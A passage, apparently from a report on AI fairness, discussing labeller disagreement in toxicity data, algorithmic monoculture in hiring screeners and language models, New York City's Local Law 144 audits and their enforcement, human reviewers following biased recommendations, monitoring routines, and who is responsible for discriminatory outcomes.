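The choice of labellers can also change the result. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a later study in which Sap and colleagues measured how strongly labellers held racist beliefs. Labellers with higher scores marked language hostile to Black people as toxic less often and objected to African American English more often.

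Other disagreements are about what a filter should flag. All four of Wang and Song's models flagged the sentence "You are human garbage", which HateCheck counts as an error because the sentence doesn't attack a protected group. Most forums would probably want to hide it, so for them the models were right. A forum should therefore compare a test's definition of hate speech with its own rules before it counts the errors.

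Perspective had a similar problem. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But its instructions allowed labellers to mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. A rude comment that was unlikely to make anyone leave could therefore count as toxic, and anyone who relied on the published definition would have misunderstood the score.

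A majority vote hides such disputes, because a comment that three of five people call abusive gets the same label as one that all five condemn. The forum can instead keep the votes, train the filter to predict 0.6 for the disputed comment and 1 for the other, and report the filter's error rates separately for comments people agreed on. The forum still has to decide what to do with the comment at 0.6. It could let each board set its own rule, so that members of an LGBTQIA+ board can use a reclaimed slur that the filter hides elsewhere, but some members of that board may not want to read it.

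## Checking for errors shared by everyone who uses the same model

The tests above examine one product at a time. But most applicants apply to several employers, so their prospects also depend on whether different employers' screeners make the same mistakes. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates. If the pairs don't overlap, all ten candidates still have a chance somewhere, but if all three companies reject the same pair, those two have no chance anywhere. Each company's error rate is 20 percent either way, and no company can tell from its own records whether the others rejected the same people.

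*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to systems that share parts, such as training data or a base model. Outcomes are homogeneous when people succeed everywhere, or fail everywhere, more often than they would if the decisions were independent.

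### From one in ten billion to one in ten

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one model in the same way, they reject the same people, so the chance is one in ten.

Most employers fall somewhere in between, because they write different job descriptions and set different cut-offs. But even a small shared fault greatly increases the chance that every employer rejects a good applicant. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants, including the same 1 percent, perhaps those with unusual careers, and their other errors are independent, about one good applicant in 100 gets ten rejections.

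*Picking on the Same Person* measures the effect as

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates.

If two employers each reject 10 percent of good applicants and their errors are independent, we would expect 1 percent of good applicants to be rejected by both. If 4 percent are actually rejected by both, dividing the actual rate by the expected rate gives a ratio of 4. Independent errors would give a ratio of 1.

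### How a better tool can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture can also hurt employers. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

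The result depends on two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking must be better on average than that ranking's second choice. A firm that chooses second then gains from having its own ranking. Second, a firm must do better against a less accurate rival, because such a rival leaves better candidates behind.

Now suppose one of two firms hires with the algorithm, which is just accurate enough that the other firm would do equally well using it or its own judgement. Either way, the second firm does worse than if both used their own judgement, because its rival now takes the best candidate more often. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm prefers to use it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

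The loss is about 4 percent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, and about 0.2 percent in another, with three firms. Under some assumptions about ranking errors there is no loss, and firms gain if the algorithm is much more accurate than people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare. These results concern the quality of the people hired and don't measure the harm to a good applicant whom the algorithm misjudges.

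### Shared failures in deployed systems

Toups and colleagues used test results from 2020 to 2022 for nine commercial systems, three for each of three tasks. The table shows results for one dataset per task. Each expected figure is the product of the three systems' error rates.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
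| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial expressions (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The observed rate was higher than expected on all eleven datasets. People also make the same mistakes as one another. When Toups and colleagues compared diagnoses from photographs of skin, dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'. But only the models' results were more homogeneous for darker skin than for lighter skin.

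The largest study of hiring, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records of 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers. The employers were clients of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games instead of résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role being filled. On average, pymetrics recommended against 41.8 percent of applications.

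Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation. If the ten decisions had been independent and made at the average rate, only about one person in 6,000 would have got none. People who apply to ten positions may choose harder ones, so the researchers allowed for each position's own rejection rate, and they still found more people rejected from every position than expected. Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

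The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people applying to a realistic range of jobs would need about 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed the applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large American companies. They found that the number of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was about what independent decisions would produce. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor, because Kline's team designed its fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which removes an ordinary reason for employers to agree. The pymetrics figures are also counts of rejections, which may or may not have been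 errors.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often give the same wrong answer, which may limit how much employers could reduce shared errors by using different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 four-choice questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. For 349 open-weight models on a harder test, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

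*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms all used one model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the share fell to about 20 percent. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been poor candidates for the job.

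On the résumés, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may be too high because Kim and colleagues defined an error as the difference between a model's rating and a person's. When the person's rating was unusual, both models appeared wrong in the same direction.

The résumé study by Bone and colleagues found shared rejections among ten open-weight models, each from a different developer. In 17.3 percent of cases, at least nine of the ten models tended to choose the other candidate. The figure was 5.6 percent for the same models before instruction training, and would be about 1 percent if each model chose at random. Most of the increase probably came from the trained models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers want. But the rate was 20.1 percent for older candidates and 14.5 percent for younger ones,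 which reflects the age bias described earlier.

### Shared faults and hard cases

Models can also get the same cases wrong because those cases are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are hard, and two models each get 38 percent of the hard questions and 2 percent of the easy ones wrong. Each model is then wrong on 20 percent of all questions. If their errors are independent within each group, both models are wrong on 7.2 percent of questions, compared with 4 percent if their errors were independent across the whole test.

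*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data Kim and colleagues had used, this time estimating the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

However, this method treats a question as hard if most models get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share can look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed independent, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models. Among the mostly open-weight models, errors still clustered by developer and model family, which the researchers take as evidence of some monoculture.

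A good applicant with an unusual résumé may be refused every interview, either because employers all use the same model, which has a peculiar fault, or because the résumé is hard for any model to judge. An employer can switch models in the first case, but a person has to read the résumé in the second.

### Does open release make this worse?

Monoculture can also arise from closed models. The pymetrics models were closed, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* notes that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 used one hiring vendor, HireVue, in 2023. Popular open-weight models may have a similar effect, since nearly half of the South Korean models counted earlier are based on a Qwen model. But vendors can change an open-weight model in more ways than a rented one, which could make their errors diverge.

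*Picking on the Same Person* tested several ways of adapting two base models, CLIP to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, and RoBERTa to classify four kinds of text. With both models, failures were more homogeneous when only a final layer was retrained than when the whole model was fine-tuned. For RoBERTa, a method that changed less than 0.1 percent of the weights produced failures about as homogeneous as those from full fine-tuning, so adaptation may help even when it changes few weights.

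The researchers were surprised that image models trained without CLIP had the most homogeneous failures. They suspect these models learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this. In a separate experiment on credit and census records, models trained on the same people's records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were almost identical. Ten forums that fine-tune different base models on the same labelled comments may therefore still hide the same harmless posts.

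Models with a common origin seem to share somewhat more errors, even after adaptation. Among Kim's 349 open-weight models, pairs with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, other things being equal. This difference is modest compared with the average agreement of 42 percent, so avoiding a popular base model would remove only some of the shared errors.

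Different prompts may help too. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models and found that the models are similar but that changing the prompt produces some variety. But *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models write less varied text and code than their source data contain, and that this is hard to correct. None of these studies had several vendors build résumé screeners from one base model, so it is unclear how much the screeners' errors would differ.

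Open release makes shared errors easier to study. Bone and colleagues could download ten models and test them all on the same candidates. The researchers who studied pymetrics needed the company's agreement, and their access to the data ended in December 2025.

### Why some researchers are less worried

Firms that rank applicants with the same model still have the same number of jobs to fill. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that once one firm hires the top candidate, the next firm chooses from a different pool. With 30 jobs and 60 applicants, 30 people can find work whether or not the firms share a model.

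Kim and colleagues simulated such a market and found that the people hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model. As *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) had predicted, the applicants the model favoured got several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one about doubled a person's chance of finding a job when all the firms used the same model, but made it seven times as high when the firms ranked people at random.

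This argument holds only if employers keep going down the list until they fill the job. An employer with a fixed cut-off may advertise again instead. If the ranking stays the same, the same people will probably be at the bottom the next time they look for work.

A shared model may also be easier to repair, because one correction can help an applicant at every employer that uses the model. With an open-weight model, however, each vendor has to install the correction.

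With separate models, improvements may not reach the people who most need them. When a commercial system in Toups's study improved, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27 percent of the errors it could have corrected, but only about 10 percent of those it did correct. In one year, Amazon's service corrected 303 errors on the takeaway reviews, but none on a review that both competitors got wrong. Correcting a shared model would help the people whom everyone rejects, but somebody has to notice the fault first. If ten employers use different models, one may hire a person the others rejected and show that they were wrong, which is less likely if they share a model.

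### Choosing partly at random

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that employers and others who use machine learning to distribute scarce goods should often leave part of the decision to chance. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that a lottery respects each person's claim to a good by giving them a chance of receiving it, even if they lose.

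Suppose 40 people are qualified for a job at each of ten employers, and each employer has time for ten interviews. If all the employers use the same ranking, ten people get every interview and 30 get none. If each employer instead draws ten names at random, about two of the 40 get no interview, on average.

An employer who chooses by lottery loses any useful information in the ranking, so a lottery makes most sense among candidates with similar scores. If a candidate's score changes by half a point when the employer repeats the request, a half-point difference between two candidates is a poor reason to choose one over the other. A deliberate lottery is also fairer than unnoticed instability in a model, because the employer decides who enters and can give everyone the same chance.

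A lottery among people above the cut-off does not help a good applicant whom the model places below it. Employers could also have someone read a random 5 percent of rejected applications. If ten employers did this, an applicant rejected by all ten screeners would have a 40 percent chance of having their application read by at least one person.

Developers can also add randomness during training. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how to train several accurate models on one dataset without all of them failing the same person. They proved that, for certain stable training methods, if errors depend on chance in training, the probability that every model fails the same person falls rapidly as more models are trained with fresh randomness.

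When the data lack the necessary examples, repetition does not help and the developer needs more data. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that a random dataset of *n* people includes none of its members is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group of one in 1,000, that chance is 37 percent in a dataset of 1,000 people and 0.7 percent in a dataset of 5,000.

### What each party could measure

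The hospital group in the earlier example can ask its vendor which base model the screener uses and how many other employers use it, since the group cannot see other employers' decisions. It can also run a second screener, built on a different model, on past applications and have people read a sample of the applications that either one rejected. If each screener rejects 10 percent of good applicants, and 5 percent are rejected by both, switching to the second screener would help only half of the good applicants whom the current one rejects, and would reject an equal number whom the current one accepts.

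A vendor with many customers can also compare their decisions about the same people. Suppose 2,000 people each applied to the same three employers, which rejected 50, 60 and 70 percent of them. If the decisions were independent, all three employers would reject about 21 percent, or 420 people. If the actual number is 700, the vendor should have someone read a sample of those applications to see how many came from good candidates.

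The vendor should also calculate impact ratios separately for each job. Across all of pymetrics's positions, the ratio between Black and White applicants was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and Black applicants sent about 26 percent of their applications to those positions.

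Only a regulator, or researchers with similar access, can compare vendors. Bone and colleagues recommend standard audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match. A regulator could send the same few thousand invented résumés to every vendor and publish the share that all of them reject. This would require no real applicants' data, and it could reveal that products sold under different names make the same decisions. As Jo and colleagues advise, the regulator should compare the result with more than one baseline, including one that allows for some résumés being harder to judge. To learn how often real applicants are shut out, it would need vendors' records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* suggests that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain them.

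## Auditing, human review and monitoring in use

A test before sale covers one version of a product on a limited set of cases. Afterwards, the vendor rewrites the prompt, employers change the cut-off score, and people apply with résumés unlike any in the test set. Somebody has to keep checking the product, but publishers, vendors and deployers can each find reasons to leave that to the others.

### Who should test a general-purpose model

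*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between providers and deployers. It defines providers as those who make a model available to others by publishing it, renting out access or hosting the files, so the term covers Hugging Face as well as Meta. Deployers are those who build the model into something people use, which would include the staffing-software firm and the hospital group in the earlier example.

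There is a good case for giving providers most of the work, because they control the training and usually have the most money, and because one fault in their model can reappear in hundreds of products. The main objection is that nobody can judge fairness without knowing the use. A minimum impact ratio makes sense for a résumé screener but not for a program that summarises meetings. A repair that helps one product can also harm another. In an example from Raman and colleagues, a model that has learned to avoid racist language may be useless for finding the clauses in old American property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. Since researchers still disagree about how much bias survives adaptation, a provider also cannot promise that a fairer base model will lead to fairer products.

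Raman and colleagues accept this objection, so they ask providers for information instead of fair outcomes. Providers should correct gross faults, study how their training decisions affect fairness later, report how the model's behaviour differs between groups of people, and disclose who uses the model. A provider that can't afford the research should release enough for outsiders to do it. Deployers should test the product in its real setting and disclose its purpose. They should also collect data on which groups their users belong to, where this is safe, and could share it only with auditors and public agencies.

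The duty to disclose users suits a company that sells access to its model, because it has a list of customers. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such list, so vendors would have to disclose which base models they use. Raman and colleagues do not ask providers to disclose training data, partly because researchers lack good methods for interpreting it. That may be too cautious. Bone and colleagues were able to trace most of an age bias in Olmo to a single stage of training because Ai2 had published the model's intermediate versions.

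### What New York City requires

The main test of compulsory audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, so it does not apply to the forum's comment filter. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

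The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool sorts people into "advance" and "reject", the ratios compare selection rates. If it gives scores, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

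The median can be a poor substitute for an employer's cut-off. In this invented example, the median score is 5, but the hospital group interviews everyone who scores 7 or more.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Score above 5 | 48 | 46 | 0.96 |
| Score 7 or more | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |

An auditor who follows the rule for scoring tools would publish 0.96, although women get interviews at 0.6 times the rate of men.

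Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The hospital group's automatic cut-off clearly qualifies. The same software would fall outside the law if a recruiter read every résumé and treated the score as one consideration among several. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

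### How many employers posted audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and notices from 13. These numbers are hard to interpret because an employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use the kind of tool the law covers, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered.

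For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though much of it may not meet the law's definition. Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous year's results.

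The published audits often contain little information about the employer that posted them. The rules allow an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random-number generator, which would make almost any tool look close to neutral.

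Missing data are a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have. If *s* is the number of people selected from a group, *a* the number who applied, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, then

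*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

Suppose a screener advances 45 percent of Black applicants (180 of 400) and 50 percent of White applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 200 applicants gave no race, and all of them were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be from 30 to 63 percent, and the ratio from 0.6 to 1.27.

If all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, 70 percent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent. That is still high enough that an employer should not treat a published ratio of 0.9 as proof of equal treatment.

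The reported results look better or worse depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96 percent of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. In their own larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, some for very small groups, and a low one can occur by chance. The law doesn't require a significance test, which would help readers judge whether a low ratio is due to chance.

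Audit results also depend on the auditor. The rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool or what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An auditor can leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the report discloses the omission. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some with no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

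### What the Comptroller found about enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, relied mostly on complaints and received few. Its commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

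In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had posted something, so the review could not show how many other employers had failed to post a required audit.

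The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, check that audits are annual, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

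Enforcement may become stricter under the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The agency's recent initiatives also cover pricing, fees and subscriptions, which will need the same staff. A bill introduced in May would create an office within the agency to take complaints about AI (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 919*, 2026). The bill refers to consumer protection laws, so it might not help job applicants.

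Connecticut's new law draws on New York's but requires notices instead of audits, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.

New York's experience is better evidence about weak enforcement than about the value of audits. So few employers took part, and so many audits used pooled or incomplete data, that nobody can say whether a complete annual audit makes hiring fairer. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard machine-readable format, and a version number for each tool. These measures would cost employers little and let researchers compare audits from year to year.

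### What human reviewers do with a biased recommendation

New York's rules treat human judgement as a reason to exempt a tool, and Colorado gives people a right to human review in some cases. Both rest on the assumption that people who see a biased recommendation will often correct it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. The candidates' names and group memberships suggested that they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without recommendations, or with recommendations that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. In some conditions the recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor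 or unimportant.

The 90 percent figure is a maximum, and participants in an experiment don't have to work with the person they choose. Professional recruiters might take more care, though they often have less time. A recruiter confirming 300 rejections in four hours has 48 seconds for each. Raman and colleagues also cite research in which human oversight often failed to prevent bias, and they criticise the exemption in Local Law 144 for this reason.

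Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person connects groups with ideas such as high or low status. Taking the test could make them 13 percent more likely to choose a candidate who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The test is cheap, but they took it just before the task, and the effect might fade during months of routine screening. An employer should not rely on it to cancel a bias as strong as the ones in the experiment.

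A more direct remedy is to have recruiters record their own judgement before they see the score. The score then cannot influence their first judgement, and the employer learns how often recruiters and the screener disagree. This takes more time, so the hospital group might do it for a random tenth of applications. Forum moderators can also decide appeals without seeing the filter's score. Showing reviewers the model's explanation is a weaker safeguard, because the explanations in Karvonen and Marks's tests never mentioned the race or gender that had changed the decision.

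An employer can also measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. It could copy 50 old résumés on which several experienced recruiters agreed, give the copies deliberately wrong scores, and mix them into a training session. Using copies keeps the wrong scores from affecting real applications. If the reviewers correct 10 of the 50, they catch an estimated 20 percent of such errors, and the true rate is probably between about 11 and 33 percent.

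Reviewers also need to see the right cases. If recruiters read only the résumés that score 7 or more, they can reject a weak candidate who scored well, but they won't see a good one who scored 5.

### A monitoring routine for the two products

The routine below is small enough for a staffing-software firm or a forum with two paid staff.

| | Résumé screener | Comment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Record for each decision | Model version, prompt, job, cut-off, score, and whether the person got an interview | Model version, threshold, score, action taken, and the result of any appeal |
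| Check every month | Selection rates by group and job type, plus a fixed set of test résumés | Share of comments hidden for each group, plus a sample that people read |
| Repeat after a change | The paired audit | HateCheck, the forum's own test cases and a new sample |
| Invite complaints | A contact address in every rejection | A notice and an appeal link on every hidden comment |
| Use when switched off | People read all applications | The filter marks comments for moderators but hides nothing |

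The record of the model version should include a hash of the file, because two different files can have the same name. Vendors and deployers may each hold only part of the record. For example, a software firm may know the prompt while the hospital group using its product knows who got an interview, so their contract should specify who combines the two. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to require that vendors announce changes and cooperate with audits.

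Information about applicants' groups should come from a voluntary form. The hospital group should store it where recruiters cannot see it and report how many people left the form blank. Some people have good reason not to answer. Raman and colleagues mention non-citizens and queer people, for whom disclosure may not be safe.

Monthly selection rates are less informative than they look when few people apply. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between two groups at the 5 percent level, an employer needs roughly

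*n* ≈ 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *g*²

applicants in each group, where *p* is the average selection rate and *g* is the gap. If the screener advances 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.8, then *p* is 0.27, *g* is 0.06 and *n* is about 860. A hospital group that receives 50 applications a month from each group would need more than 17 months. A vendor with 20 such customers would have enough data in a month, but it should still look at each job type separately.

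The fixed test set gives a quicker warning. The firm runs the same 1,000 pairs of résumés every month and compares the answers with last month's. If the model, prompt and settings are unchanged, the answers should differ only by the usual variation between repeated runs. A larger difference means something has changed, perhaps the software on the server or, with a rented model, the model itself. This check can't detect changes in the people who apply, so the firm still needs the real selection rates.

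Checking many numbers every month produces false alarms. A vendor that tests four groups each month at the 5 percent level makes 48 comparisons a year and can expect two or three alarms even if nothing has changed. A common solution in factories is to react only when a rate moves more than three standard errors from its usual value:

alarm limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

At its original threshold, the forum's filter hides 286 of the 5,000 comments a month that mention a particular identity group, or 5.7 percent. The formula gives a limit of about 6.7 percent, or 335 hidden comments. If the filter hides 400 one month, the owner should read a sample of them before changing anything. The filter may be working correctly if abuse rose that month, perhaps after a news event. If most of the additional comments are harmless, the filter has a fault. The owner should apply a lower limit in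 the same way, since a sudden fall could mean that people have found new ways to spell an insult.

The vendor should repeat the full test whenever it changes the base model, compresses it, rewrites the prompt or moves the cut-off, and before it sells the screener for a new type of job. Even changes that look trivial can affect the results, as when company details widened the race gap in Karvonen and Marks's tests. A full test once a year is therefore not enough for a vendor that edits its prompt every week.

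Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working properly. A rejected applicant sees one decision and can't compare it with anyone else's. In New York, many people who tried to complain may have failed to reach the right office. An employer can make complaints more useful by recording the job, date and model version with each one, so that repeated complaints about the same version stand out.

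Finally, the vendor and deployer should agree on a rule for switching the product off before they need it. The hospital group might stop using the cut-off if a paired audit finds a statistically significant gap of more than two points, or if results on the fixed test set change and nobody can explain why within two days. One named person should be able to do this without the sales department's approval. The group should then use its records to find everyone the faulty version rejected and have people read those applications again. If it hasn't recorded which version handled each application, it will have to re-read them all or guess which were affected.

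### Telling users about a flaw in an open model

If the staffing firm's monthly check reveals a fault in the published weights of its base model, the firm can fix its own prompt or choose another model. Hundreds of other products may still have the same fault.

The firm can open a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, but, like a warning from the publisher, it reaches only people who return to the page. A vendor that downloaded the file a year ago has little reason to return, and one that built on somebody else's adaptation may never have visited the page. A publisher that requires people to share their contact details before downloading has a list of those people, but not of anyone they passed the model on to.

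Public collections of incident reports, such as the AI Incident Database, can show that similar failures keep occurring, but only if somebody recognises each failure first. Raman and colleagues think such reports work better for striking incidents than for subtle, widespread unfairness, which people may not notice even when it affects them. Somebody will probably report a chatbot that insults a customer, but a screening tool that makes women lose one interview in thirty will probably go unreported unless somebody compares the records. If a report identifies the product but not its base model, other vendors can't tell from it that they have the same problem.

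When someone finds a security hole in a shared software component, a public database gives it an identifier and lists the affected versions, and automatic tools warn developers whose programs include one of them. A similar system could work for models and datasets if vendors kept a list of all those in their products, with hashes, and if flaw reports gave the affected hashes. Fine-tuning changes a model's hash, however, so the list would also have to record the models it was fine-tuned from. Many model pages lack that information, and a fault in the original model may not survive in the fine-tuned one.

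A flaw report should include the test that revealed the fault, such as a set of paired résumés. If the model is open-weight, every vendor that hears of the report can run the same test on its own product and find out within hours whether the product is affected. The report should also state the exact model version, prompt, settings, size of the gap in results and margin of error, so that others can tell a real fault from noise.

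Vendors can also name the base model in their product's documentation, so that employers can search for known faults and researchers who find one can contact the firms that use the model. Raman and colleagues want this kind of disclosure because without it, providers and deployers can blame each other when a product discriminates. Vendors that object to revealing a trade secret could instead give the name in confidence to a regulator, which could pass on warnings. Until such a system exists, the staffing firm should check the pages for its base model and any models it was built from every month, and tell its customers what it finds.

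## Who should answer for harm: the arguments

Suppose a publisher releases an open-weight model and warns that it may reflect social biases. The staffing-software firm in the earlier example reads the warning, builds its résumé screener on the model anyway, and never runs a paired audit. The hospital group interviews everyone who scores 7 or more. A qualified billing clerk scores 6.8, but the same résumé would have scored 7.4 under a different name. She loses the interview because of her name, although nobody intended this.

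The question of who should answer for the rejection can mean who should have prevented it or who should compensate her. The answers may differ, since an employer may owe compensation for a faulty tool even if only the vendor could have found the fault.

### Five grounds for responsibility

| Ground | Publisher | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Trained a model that scores some names lower | Turned the model into a score for applicants | Set the cut-off and rejected her |
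| Foreseeing it | Could expect bias somewhere, but did not know of this product | Knew the use and had read the warning | Knew what a low score would cost her |
| Preventing it at least cost | Could repair the model once for everybody | Could run a paired audit | Could ask for an audit, or have people read some rejected applications |
| Profiting from it | Earned nothing from this sale | Earned a fee | Saved recruiters' time |
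| Having promised to prevent it | Promised nothing | May have advertised a fair tool | May have advertised equal opportunity |

The argument from causation applies to the publisher, the vendor and the employer. The arguments from foresight and profit apply mainly to the vendor and the employer, though a publisher can also gain indirectly, for example in reputation. How far the argument from promises applies to each party depends on what it told its customers or applicants.

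Cost is harder to judge. Suppose 500 vendors use the model. If each spends $2,000 repairing its own product, the total is $1 million, while the publisher might repair the model for $200,000. The publisher's repair would then be cheaper, but only if it still works after vendors adapt the model, and the evidence on that is mixed. Every vendor also needs a paired audit even if the publisher repairs the model, because the vendor's own prompt can create a gap. The cheapest arrangement may be for the publisher to repair the model and each vendor to test its product.

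### Holding the user of the model responsible

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks governments should regulate applications of AI instead of the development of models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Howard argues that a model's creator cannot prevent every harmful use of it, just as the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor cannot. He also argues that if creators were liable, only big businesses with well-funded lawyers could make such tools.

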